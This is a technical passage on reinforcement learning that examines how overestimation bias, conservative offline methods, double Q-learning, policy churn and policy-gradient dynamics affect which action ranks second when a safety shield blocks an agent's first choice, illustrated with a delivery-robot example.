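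The two problems differ mostly in scale. Most of FrozenLake's first choices lead by enough that errors of several points don't change them. When the action gap is small, even errors that average zero can change the agent's choice, as *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) explains.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as a log of what other robots did, without acting during training. If none of those robots took the detour at the crossing, the network still outputs a value for it, but the log contains no outcomes to check that value against.

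Suppose that value is 12. The detour becomes the robot's first choice, and the error spreads to earlier states. The target for the road to the crossing uses the highest value available there, so it becomes $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, when it should be 9. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how the maximum selects an overrated action that the data don't cover and how later updates pass the error backwards.

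Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced, lowers the values of poorly supported actions. In a single state, a simplified version minimises

$$c\left[\sum_a \mu(a)Q(a) - \sum_a p(a)Q(a)\right] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a p(a)\left[Q(a) - y(a)\right]^2$$

Here $p(a)$ is the action's share of the data, $y(a)$ is its ordinary target, $\mu(a)$ sets how the downward pressure is divided among the actions, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term keeps the values close to their targets. Setting the derivative to zero gives

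$$Q(a) = y(a) - c\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{p(a)} - 1\right)$$

The less often an action appears in the data, the more its estimated value falls. If an action never appears, training only lowers its estimate, because no target counteracts the decrease.

Suppose the robot's log covers all four actions and the targets happen to be correct. With $c = 0.2$ and the downward pressure divided equally, the values are:

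| Action | Share of the log | Correct value | Conservative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 78% | 10 | 10.14 |
| Wait | 1% | 9 | 4.20 |
| Detour | 20% | 6 | 5.95 |
| Park | 1% | 2 | −2.80 |

Crossing is still the first choice, but the detour is now second, because the method ranks the alternative with the most support in the data above the best one. If the shield blocks crossing for one step, the robot takes the detour and loses 3 compared with waiting.

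With only ten records of waiting, that caution could be reasonable. But for a given $c$, the penalty depends on an action's share of the data and not on the number of records. Waiting would get the same penalty if the log contained 1,000 examples of it. (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues show that a smaller $c$ is enough when there is more data, but someone has to choose it.)

The most common version of CQL lowers values more for actions whose current values are high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the effect as a penalty on actions that appear in the data less often than a softmax over their Q-values would predict. The method's main guarantee covers the average value under the policy, which may hardly depend on the second choice. It does not give a lower bound for every action's value, as the survey also points out. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues themselves warn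 that CQL may overestimate the values of actions that are common in the data, as it does slightly for crossing in the table.

Being common in the data doesn't make an action good, either. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL on mixtures of expert and random behaviour in two simulated walking and running tasks. Performance fell as the share of random behaviour rose. (These tasks have continuous actions, so they are only indirect evidence about rankings of discrete ones.)

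### Keeping a record of what the agent tried

Nagarajan and colleagues more recently tried to make better use of limited experience by adding a layer to the network that spreads each update across all the actions in a state. In the tabular version with four actions and their usual setting, an update that raises the taken action's value by 7 units raises each of the others by 6.

This can bring rarely taken actions to roughly the right level sooner, but it doesn't help rank them. The gap between the taken action and each of the others changes by 1 unit, the same as in ordinary Q-learning with the same step size, and the gaps among the other actions don't change. The layer reduced overestimation in all 57 Atari games tested. But the measure of overestimation compared predicted returns with the returns the agent achieved in evaluation, which mainly tests the values of its first choices.

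In *β-DQN*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) train an additional network to estimate how often each action appears in the agent's stored experience of a state. They then compare choosing the action with the highest Q-value overall with choosing the action with the highest Q-value among those whose estimated share is above 5%.

The restricted rule performed better overall. Its advantage was large in a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders, where Zhang and colleagues conclude that many overrated actions still needed correcting. In a maze task called SimpleCrossing-Hard, the two rules performed about equally well, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent had explored fully.

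Their experiment is about first choices, but a designer who has kept the training data could apply the same check to a runner-up. With four actions and 10% exploration, however, each alternative makes up only 2.5% of the samples, so a 5% threshold would reject all of them at the robot's crossing, even after 250 samples each. Requiring a minimum number of samples instead would avoid that, and if no allowed action reached the minimum, the system could use the fixed safe action.

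## Overestimation, near ties and the order of the remaining actions

Even when an agent has tried every action often enough for its value estimates to be right on average, the highest estimate in a state tends to be too high, because an action can rank first by being good or by having a large positive error. Researchers call this overestimation bias.

Let $Q(a)$ be an action's true value and $\hat Q(a)$ its estimate. The highest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any particular action $b$, so

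$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat Q(a)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(b)\right] = Q(b)$$

This is true of every action, including the best one, so the expected maximum of the estimates is at least the maximum of the true values. The expected maximum is strictly greater if another action's estimate sometimes exceeds the best action's.

### How much of the bias reaches the runner-up

If four actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$, the estimates ranked from highest to lowest have average errors of about $1.03s$, $0.30s$, $-0.30s$ and $-1.03s$. If the shield blocks whichever action ranks first, the second-ranked action's estimate is too high by only $0.30s$ on average.

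If the designers instead remove one action in advance, whatever its estimate, the highest of the other three estimates is too high by $0.85s$ on average. The removed action would have ranked first a quarter of the time, leaving the second-highest estimate, which is too high by $0.30s$. The rest of the time the highest estimate remains, which is too high by $1.03s$, so the average is $0.75 \times 1.03s + 0.25 \times 0.30s \approx 0.85s$.

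Both figures can describe the same shield, one that always forbids crossing. The average bias is $0.85s$ over all states where this rule applies, and $0.30s$ over the states where crossing ranked first and the shield had to intervene. When the shield intervenes, it usually removes the largest error along with the blocked action.

The average bias falls less between the first choice and the runner-up when there are more actions. It falls from $1.54s$ to $1.00s$ with ten actions, and from $1.82s$ to $1.35s$ with eighteen.

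The bias also depends on how close the true values are. On average, the higher of two estimates exceeds the best action's true value by $0.56s$ if the actions are equally good, by $0.20s$ if one is better by $s$, and by $0.01s$ if one is better by $3s$.

Overestimation can occur even without random noise. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* with an example in which ten actions were equally good in every state. They fitted a curve to each action's exact values at a few sampled states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The curves were wrong in different places, so the highest of the ten was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves matched all the sampled points but had larger errors between them, which made the overestimates worse.

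They also proved a lower bound on the overestimation that doesn't require independent errors. If $m$ actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero and have a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With four actions and $C = 1$, the bound is 0.58. The overestimation is this small only when three estimates are each 0.58 too high and the fourth is 1.73 too low. In that case, blocking the first choice doesn't reduce the overestimation, because the runner-up has the same error.

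### When the bias changes the order

A bias that is the same for every action doesn't affect the ranking. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) points out that differences in overestimation mislead agents.

Such differences come from low visit counts and also from the choices that follow each action. Suppose the detour leads to a junction with ten equally good side streets. The robot has tried each one 16 times, and single samples have a standard deviation of 10, so each estimate has a standard error of 2.5. The highest of the ten estimates is too high by $1.54 \times 2.5 = 3.85$ on average. Q-learning uses that maximum in the target for the detour, so the detour's stored value is too high by $0.9 \times 3.85 \approx 3.5$, which makes it 9.5 instead of 6.

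The detour now ranks between crossing (valued at 10) and waiting (valued at 9). When the shield blocks crossing for one step, the robot takes the detour and loses 3. Until then, the mistake doesn't affect the values of earlier states, because their targets use only the highest value at the crossing, which is still 10.

Döring and colleagues analyse a similar problem. An agent chooses between two sides, each of which leads to a further choice among $k$ actions with normally distributed rewards. After $N$ samples of each action, the overestimate for a side is at least

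$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}} \cdot \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the robot's junction this gives at least 2.3. Halving the bound takes four times as many samples. If the worse side has noisier rewards or more actions, the agent can come to prefer it.

When an overrated action does rank first, the error spreads to earlier states through bootstrapping, the use of the agent's own estimates in its targets. If taking the maximum added the same bias $b$ in every state, the total bias $B$ in the stored values would satisfy

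$$B = \gamma(B + b) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad B = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

That is $9b$ for a discount factor of 0.9 and $99b$ for 0.99. An error that large would still leave the order of the actions intact if it were the same for every state and action. But van Hasselt and colleagues argue that in practice the errors differ between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads false information about which states are better.

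They found evidence of this in Atari games. In the six games they show, a standard DQN's estimates were consistently higher than the returns its policy achieved. In two games the overestimates were extreme, and the agent's scores fell when they began. Raising every action's estimate equally wouldn't have lowered the scores, so the errors had probably changed some of the agent's first choices. They tracked only the highest estimate in each state, which gives no direct information about second choices.

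### Double Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning uses the same estimates to select the best next action and to value it. An action selected because of a positive error is then valued with that same error. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and trains them on different experience. One set selects the action and the other values it:

$$\text{target for } Q_A = r + \gamma\, Q_B\left(s', \arg\max_a Q_A(s',a)\right)$$

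At the robot's junction, $Q_A$ would still select a side street with a positive error. But $Q_B$'s errors are independent, so its estimate for that street would be right on average. The detour's expected value would return to 6 and the ranking would be correct again.

So double Q-learning can repair the order when the problem is bias from later states, but it doesn't remove the noise in the estimates being ranked. If four equally good actions have unbiased estimates with errors of size $s$, the first-ranked estimate is still $1.03s$ too high on average, whichever method produced them. Each of double Q-learning's two sets of estimates also learns from only half the experience, so the estimates are noisier unless the agent combines the two sets when it acts.

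Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks as Double DQN. A DQN already keeps an older copy of the network in training, called the target network. In Double DQN, the current network selects the next action and the target network estimates its value. The estimates were much closer to the actual returns, and scores improved in several games.

*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy for the bias. The older copy shares much of its training with the current network, so their errors are likely to be similar. If these errors are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the bias for four equally good actions is $1.03\rho s$. With a correlation of 0.8, about four-fifths of the original bias would remain.

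Double Q-learning can also produce values that are too low. If one next action is better than the others, $Q_A$ sometimes selects a worse one, and $Q_B$ then gives a fair estimate of that action's lower value. This underestimate can also be uneven. Döring and colleagues built a small grid world with a goal, a less valuable fake goal and a region of noisy, low rewards. Q-learning overrated the actions that led into the noisy region, while double Q-learning underestimated values because of the differences that the fake goal and the noise created.

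### Later corrections

Many later methods are more pessimistic. Clipped double Q-learning computes its target from the lower of two estimates, and Maxmin Q-learning takes the minimum over a larger set of estimates.

Taking the minimum of an action's value estimates lowers uncertain values more than certain ones. For two independent estimates with errors of size $s$, the lower one is $0.56s$ too low on average. This can stop an action with an uncertain value from ranking too high, but it can also push a good action below a worse one whose value is more certain.

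Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, make this pessimism stronger where the estimates disagree. Their target is

$$y = r + \gamma\left[Q_{\min} - \alpha\,\sigma_Q\right]$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest of several networks' estimates for the next state and action, $\sigma_Q$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ here sets the strength of the penalty.

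Suppose the true value of the state after waiting is 10, and two networks estimate it at 12 and 8, which gives a standard deviation of 2. Both networks correctly estimate the value of the state after the detour at 6.67. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the targets are 6.3 for waiting and 6 for the detour, so the order is right even though the value of waiting is far too low. With $\alpha = 1$, the target for waiting falls to 5.4, which is below the detour's 6, so the order is wrong.

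Soffair and Katz tested values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 on six simulated movement tasks. The average improvement was highest at $\alpha = 0.2$, between 18% and 19% for both algorithms they modified. These tasks have continuous actions, so there is no list of remaining actions to rank. The scores are also averages of the best-performing results over five runs, and selecting the best of several noisy results adds its own upward bias.

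ADDQ, Döring and colleagues' method, deals more directly with differences between actions. It learns a distribution of possible returns for each action and compares that distribution's variance with the average variance in the same state. It then mixes the ordinary and double estimates to form the target. The double estimate gets a weight of 75% if the action's variance is more than 1.25 times the average, 25% if it is less than 0.75 times the average, and 50% otherwise.

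In the grid world, ADDQ had much smaller biases than Q-learning or double Q-learning. On ten Atari games it scored better overall than the methods it combines, and it never failed completely. Smaller differences in bias should help rank the actions more accurately, including those below the first choice. But Döring and colleagues did not measure how often the second-ranked action was the best alternative.

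### How often near ties swap, and what it costs

Even without bias, noise can put two actions in the wrong order, and how often it does so depends on the difference between their true values. The action gap is this difference for the two best actions in a state. When a shield blocks the first choice, the relevant difference is between the two best *allowed* actions. At the robot's crossing, the action gap is 1, but the difference between waiting and the detour is 3.

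Let $D$ be the gap between two actions whose estimates have independent normal errors of size $s$. The difference between the estimates then has a mean of $D$ and a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. The worse action ranks higher when this difference is negative, which has probability

$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{D}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A swap costs $D$, so the expected loss is $D \times P(\text{swap})$.

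| True gap | Chance of a swap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1s$ | 47% | $0.05s$ |
| $0.5s$ | 36% | $0.18s$ |
| $1.06s$ | 23% | $0.24s$ |
| $2s$ | 8% | $0.16s$ |
| $3s$ | 1.7% | $0.05s$ |
| $4s$ | 0.2% | $0.01s$ |

For a given size of error, the loss is greatest when the gap is about $1.06s$. Swaps are common when the gap is tiny, but each one costs little. When it is large, a swap would be expensive but hardly ever happens. (The expected loss is also the amount by which double Q-learning undervalues a next state with two such actions, before discounting, because it gives a fair value to an action that is sometimes the wrong one.)

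With a gap of 3 between waiting and the detour, the robot would lose an average of 0.05 per one-step block from errors of size 1 and 0.72 from errors of size 3.

Errors that two actions share don't affect their order. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of their difference is $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With a gap equal to $s$, the chance of a swap is 24% for independent errors and 1.3% when the correlation is 0.9. Because a neural network's values share internal features, their errors are probably somewhat correlated. This may help explain why the FrozenLake agent usually ranked its second choice correctly despite large errors in its values.

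### Small gaps in video games

Near ties are common when each action lasts only a moment, since the agent can correct a poor action at the next step. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports an example from an agent trained with Double DQN on the Atari game Seaquest. The average gap between the agent's two highest Q-values was roughly 0.04, while the average value of a state was about 15. An error of 0.3% of the state's value in only one of the two Q-values would be enough to swap the actions.

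If these learned gaps are accurate, taking the second choice once would lower the return very little. But if the shield intervened at every step, losing 0.04 each time with a discount factor of 0.99 would total $0.04/(1-0.99) = 4$, more than a quarter of the average state value.

An average gap can also hide large differences between states. Wang and colleagues explain that in Enduro, a racing game, steering hardly matters on an empty road but matters a lot when another car is directly ahead. A shield that prevents collisions would intervene mostly when a car is ahead, so the average gap over a whole game could understate the harm from a wrong substitute.

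Their dueling network separates the overall value of a state from the differences between its actions:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \left[A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} A(s,b)\right]$$

Here $V(s)$ is a level shared by every action in a state, $A(s,a)$ is a score for each action, and $m$ is the number of actions. An error in $V(s)$ therefore can't change the actions' order. Wang and colleagues say that this makes the network robust to the small amounts of noise that reorder actions in an ordinary network.

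One experiment in "Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" compared learned values with exact ones for every action in a small maze of corridors. The agent followed the best policy except for one random action in a thousand, so it rarely took the alternatives. With five actions, the dueling network learned about as fast as an ordinary one. With ten or twenty, its squared error was lower than the ordinary network's. However, the added actions all did nothing, so their order made no difference. Squared error can also fall without any improvement in the ranking.

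### The first choice keeps changing during training

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often an agent's first choice changes while it is learning. For two types of agent in 15 Atari games, they compared a network with a copy one update older, using states from the agent's stored experience.

A single update changed the first choice in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with memory. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the figure was still about 5%. Over the ten million updates of a typical DQN run, the first choice in an average state changes about a million times. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the first choice in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the correct answer is about one.

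A fixed policy's ranking therefore depends partly on when training stopped. One more update would have changed the first choice in perhaps one state in twenty. Schaul and colleagues didn't count changes lower in the ranking, but the share of states where any part of the order changes must be at least as high, because a change of first choice also changes the order.

In an extreme case from their appendix, two actions have almost the same true value, and both estimates start far too low. If the agent updates the estimates alternately, the action updated last can rank first every time, so the ranking may reflect only the order of the updates.

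Much of the churn seems harmless, because scores stay level while it continues. Schaul and colleagues could calculate the exact values in Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Long after the agent had learned to play perfectly, most changes were in states where the best actions were tied. The Atari results are less clear, because most swaps weren't between actions known to have the same effect. Actions with different effects can still be equally valuable, though.

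Churn may even make near-tied runners-up more reliable, because the agent tries both actions often if they keep swapping places. The earlier estimate of 250 samples for each alternative assumed that the greedy action never changed. Schaul and colleagues found that in many games the agent learned well without random actions after the initial phase, because churn provided enough variety. When they also removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour, performance often collapsed. They suggest that churn mainly makes the agent explore actions that look nearly optimal, so it would give less experience of an action that looks clearly worse.

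They attribute churn to noisy updates in a network where each update can affect every state and action. Churn fell sharply when they froze the deeper layers and trained only a linear function. A lower learning rate also reduced churn in Catch, so lowering it before fixing the policy might make the policy's ranking of actions less arbitrary.

### Widening the gap can change the second choice

Another way to make the first choice more stable is to lower the values of the other actions, as the gap-widening rules from the paper with the cake example do. Let $\mathcal{T}Q(s,a)$ be the ordinary Q-learning target, averaged over possible next states, and let $V(s)$ be the highest current value in the state. Bellemare and colleagues proved that a new rule $\mathcal{T}'$ will preserve an optimal first choice, and won't shrink the gaps below it, if

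$$\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - \alpha\left[V(s) - Q(s,a)\right] \;\le\; \mathcal{T}'Q(s,a) \;\le\; \mathcal{T}Q(s,a)$$

for some constant $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1. The theorem assumes that the agent can store every value exactly.

Under these conditions, the values of the other actions may depend on where training started, and they need not converge. If an action's true value is $D$ below the best, its long-run gap can be anywhere between $D$ and $D/(1-\alpha)$. The robot's true gaps are 1 for waiting and 4 for the detour, so waiting is certain to stay second only if $1/(1-\alpha) < 4$, that is, if $\alpha < 0.75$.

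Three rules from the paper have different effects on the robot's values:

| Action | Ordinary Q-value | Advantage learning, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Consistent rule | Lazy rule, $\alpha = 0.9$ (one possible result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Detour | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Park | 2 | −6 | 2 | 2 |

Advantage learning always subtracts the full $\alpha[V(s) - Q(s,a)]$. In the limit, this multiplies every gap by $1/(1-\alpha)$, or 2 in the table, so the order doesn't change. But parking is still worth 2, and a designer who compared that with the detour's stored value of 2 would wrongly conclude that they were equally good.

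Wider gaps can protect the second choice from errors that the network adds when it stores the values. If those errors have size 3, doubling the gap between waiting and the detour reduces the chance of a swap from 24% to 8%. But if the errors come from limited data, advantage learning multiplies them by the same factor as the gaps, so the wrong order remains.

The consistent rule assumes that if an action leaves the agent in the same state, the agent will repeat it. For waiting, this means waiting forever, which is worth 0. Crossing still ranks first, but waiting falls from second to last. If the shield blocks crossing for one step, the robot now takes the detour and loses 3. If it blocks crossing permanently, the detour is the right choice, and the new ranking avoids the regret of 6 that the ordinary Q-values would cause.

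Bellemare and colleagues include the lazy rule as a curiosity. It raises an action's value only if the new value would be close enough to the best one. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the robot's stored value for waiting could stay at 5 indefinitely. The ordinary target is 9, but the rule updates the value only if the target exceeds $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 5 = 9.5$. The detour would then rank second even with unlimited data and no noise.

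Gap-widening can improve first choices in practice. Advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN in 37 of 60 Atari games and worse in one. Schaul and colleagues found that it also reduced churn substantially. Neither result shows how well the agents would have played if their first choices had been blocked.

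## What the leftover probabilities mean in policies trained by reinforcement

A policy-gradient agent learns its logits directly instead of ranking actions by Q-values. It tries actions and adjusts the network to make those with better returns more likely. The logits needn't estimate what the actions are worth, so the leftover probabilities may contain little information about which alternatives are good.

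### When probabilities carry values

They are most informative when training includes an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

A policy's entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. When training includes an entropy bonus, the agent maximises its reward plus $\tau$ times the entropy, where $\tau$ is called the temperature. This discourages the policy from settling on one action too early.

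Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the ideal policy for this kind of objective. With a plain entropy bonus, it is a softmax of the Q-values divided by the temperature:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

If $\tau$ is 1 and one action is twice as likely as another, the more likely action is worth $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ more. The leftover probabilities then rank the alternatives correctly and show how far apart their values are.

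The Q-values in this formula include the entropy bonuses that the agent will collect later. Suppose the delivery robot gets a bonus for each decision at the crossing and none after it leaves, so waiting lets it collect more. With $\tau = 1$, waiting is worth 9.4 instead of 9, and the ideal probabilities are about 64% for crossing, 35% for waiting, 1.2% for the detour and 0.02% for parking. The order is right, although waiting now appears to be worth 3.4 more than the detour instead of 3. With $\tau = 2$, waiting is worth 10.7 and becomes the first choice, because the bonuses outweigh what the robot loses by the delay.

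Many policy-gradient programs instead apply the bonus to the update in the current state but don't count it towards future returns. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) shows that this kind of training also settles on a softmax of values, in this case the ordinary Q-values of the randomised policy, with no bonuses included. With $\tau = 1$, waiting would be worth 8.7, because the robot sometimes does something other than cross at the next step.

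A designer must know the temperature $\tau$ to read values from the probabilities. Someone who assumes a temperature of 1 when it was 0.1 will overstate every difference in value tenfold, but will still rank the actions correctly.

Training must also have converged. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that with an entropy bonus the remaining error shrinks exponentially with training time. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) shows that the bonus can reduce ordinary reward by at most $\tau \log m/(1-\gamma)$ for $m$ actions. For the robot this limit is 13.9 with $\tau = 1$, more than the whole value of crossing, and 1.4 with $\tau = 0.1$. A designer who wants good first choices will therefore prefer a low temperature, but a low temperature makes some actions too rare to learn about. At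 $\tau = 0.1$, the ideal probability of the detour is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The robot would stop trying the detour long before its probability got that low, so the detour's final logit would depend on what happened early in training.

The network must also be able to represent the right values. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the settled policy can be read as a fit of log-probabilities to Q-values, and they expect the formula to hold only approximately in a network. The fit weights each action by how often the policy takes it, so an error for an action with a probability of 1% counts one-eightieth as much as an equal error for one with a probability of 80%.

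Some training methods penalise distance from a reference policy, which may itself come from imitation, instead of rewarding entropy. Schulman and colleagues show that the ideal policy is then proportional to the reference probability times $e^{Q/\tau}$. Waiting is worth 3 more than the detour, but if the reference gave the detour 50% and waiting 1%, waiting would be only $0.02 \times e^3 \approx 0.4$ times as likely with $\tau = 1$. Dividing each action's probability by its reference probability would restore the right order.

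Some practical evidence suggests that entropy bonuses produce useful alternatives. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) describes a robot that must push an object past an obstacle absent during training. The policy from standard training always hits the obstacle, while the one trained with an entropy bonus uses many routes, some of which still work. Adding the obstacle is similar to blocking a first choice, but success on some routes doesn't show that the second most likely route is the second best.

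### How ordinary training moves the logits

Without a substantial entropy bonus, the probabilities needn't reflect values at all. Policy-gradient training compares each action with the policy's average. The advantage of an action is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,Q(s,b)$$

Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, sets out what one sample does to the logits. If the agent takes action $c$, the changes are

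$$\Delta z_c = \eta\,(1-\pi(c \mid s))\,A(s,c), \qquad \Delta z_o = -\eta\,\pi(o \mid s)\,A(s,c) \ \text{ for every other action } o$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To find the expected change, we average over the actions the policy might take. The advantages average to zero under the policy, so most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_a] = \eta\,\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

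An action's expected update is proportional to its own probability, so the logit of an unlikely action hardly moves. Here is one update for a single decision with three actions:

| Action | Probability | True return | Advantage | Expected logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.0 | +0.092 | $+0.0736\,\eta$ |
| B | 0.02 | 0.9 | −0.008 | $-0.00016\,\eta$ |
| C | 0.18 | 0.5 | −0.408 | $-0.0734\,\eta$ |

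B is nearly as good as A, but its logit falls slightly because the policy's average return is already 0.908. If a shield blocked A at this point, the second-ranked action would be C, with a regret of 0.4.

B eventually overtakes C because training keeps lowering C's probability. With a learning rate of 0.1 and exact expected updates, A reaches a probability of 95% after about 230 updates and 99% after about 1,550. B passes C only after about 5,900 updates, when both have a probability of 0.16%. An engineer watching the agent's returns would have little reason to train that long. If training stops earlier, C is second because it started with a higher probability than B.

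Real updates use sampled actions, so they depend partly on chance. In 100 decisions, the policy above takes B twice on average, and there is a 13% chance that it never does. If it took B once and the return happened to be 0.5 above B's average, B's logit would rise by $0.48\,\eta$, about 3,000 times the size of the expected change and in the opposite direction.

Sampling A also affects the probabilities of the other two actions, regardless of their value. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, explains that rewarding one action lowers the probability of all others, including good ones, while penalising it raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If A's return were 0.1 below average, C's logit would rise by $0.018\,\eta$ and B's by $0.002\,\eta$, because C is nine times as likely as B.

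Changing the temperature of the finished policy doesn't repair the order. This means dividing all the logits by the same positive number before the softmax, which changes the probabilities but not their ranking. At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities would be about 0.61, 0.10 and 0.29. B is less neglected but still third. (The temperature of an entropy bonus during *training* can change the order, as it did when the robot came to prefer waiting.)

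### Unlikely actions and mediocre ones

Better gradient estimates would remove the effect of chance, but the rewards of initially unlikely actions would still have little influence on the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies exact gradients for a one-step problem with a linear softmax policy. It compares training on two reward functions that differ only for outputs that are improbable at the start. For any fixed length of training, the two resulting policies stay as close as desired if the initial probability of those outputs is low enough.

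So training would produce almost the same policy whether an action was excellent or terrible. This guarantee is limited because the required probability shrinks exponentially with training time, and because the theorem measures total differences in probability, so two policies that count as close could still rank their rarest actions differently. But a designer can't rely on such small differences to judge what the actions are worth.

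Shang and colleagues also prove that a policy can come to favor a mediocre action before a better one. In their simulations, the best action earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre action started out more likely than the best, the policy concentrated on it and stalled there. The delay was longer when the best action's initial probability was lower.

A policy fixed during such a stall ranks the best action below a mediocre one. If a shield blocked the mediocre action, the substitute could be better, but only if the best action had already become more probable than the bad ones. When the researchers gave the mediocre action a reward of −1 from the start, the policy moved directly towards the best action. Masking an action throughout training should have a similar effect, since the other actions then share all the probability.

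The stall may also occur in larger models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, rewarding each constraint separately sometimes led it to learn only the easy one. In some other cases, the model learned both quickly.

The wait can be much longer in problems with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that the number of updates needed can be the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with the effective horizon. This worst case applies even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy.

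Some newer methods give rare discoveries more weight. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) keeps the update nearly at full strength when an unlikely action does better than average and almost removes it when such an action does worse. That should help an agent find a better first choice, but it does less for a second choice like B, whose true advantage is negative once the policy mostly takes A.

### How training suppresses an action before it is needed

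The examples so far treat each decision separately, but in a neural network, learning that an action is useless in one state can also make it less likely in others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects actions that are only occasionally possible.

In the paper's example, an agent must walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase at the end. It can choose to descend at any time, but the action has an effect only on the staircase. While the agent is still learning to walk down the corridor, training lowers the probability of descending in every state it visits. The network represents the staircase and the corridor with similar internal features, so the probability falls on the staircase too. By the time the agent gets there, it may hardly ever try to descend.

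To analyse this, they write each logit as $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features describing the state and $w_a$ holds the weights for action $a$. The features are shared by all actions, and in a neural network they correspond to the activations just before the output layer. Let $s^*$ be a state that the agent hasn't visited and in which action $a$ is valid. The theorem has two conditions:

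- In every visited state, action $a$ is invalid and worth less than the best valid action by some margin.
- The features of $s^*$ have a positive inner product with a weighted average of the features of visited states. The weight of each state is the probability of $a$ there times the size of its negative advantage.

Under these conditions, each update lowers the logit of $a$ in $s^*$ by a positive amount $\kappa_t$. If all $n$ actions start with equal probability, then after $T$ updates

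$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \kappa_t$$

With 43 actions and a total push of $K_T = 5$, the probability is at most 0.016%, compared with 2.3% at the start.

The first condition is slightly too weak for the proof. An action can be worse than the best one and still better than the policy's average, in which case training raises its logit. The proof works if the invalid action is worse than average, which is plausible when it only wastes a turn.

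The bound is exponential in the total push, not in the number of updates. Each push is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so pushes weaken as the action becomes rare. If an update lowers the logit by 0.1 when the probability is 2%, a similar update lowers it by only 0.01 when the probability is 0.2%.

An entropy bonus with coefficient $\beta$ counteracts very low probabilities. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a floor of

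$$\exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Two of the three networks in their experiments used $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Even if no reward exceeded 1, the floor would be $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is zero for practical purposes. The derivation also relies on the bonus acting in $s^*$ itself, although the agent hasn't yet visited that state. A larger $\beta$ would raise the floor, at the price of a more random policy that learns more slowly.

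### The experiments in Craftax and MiniHack

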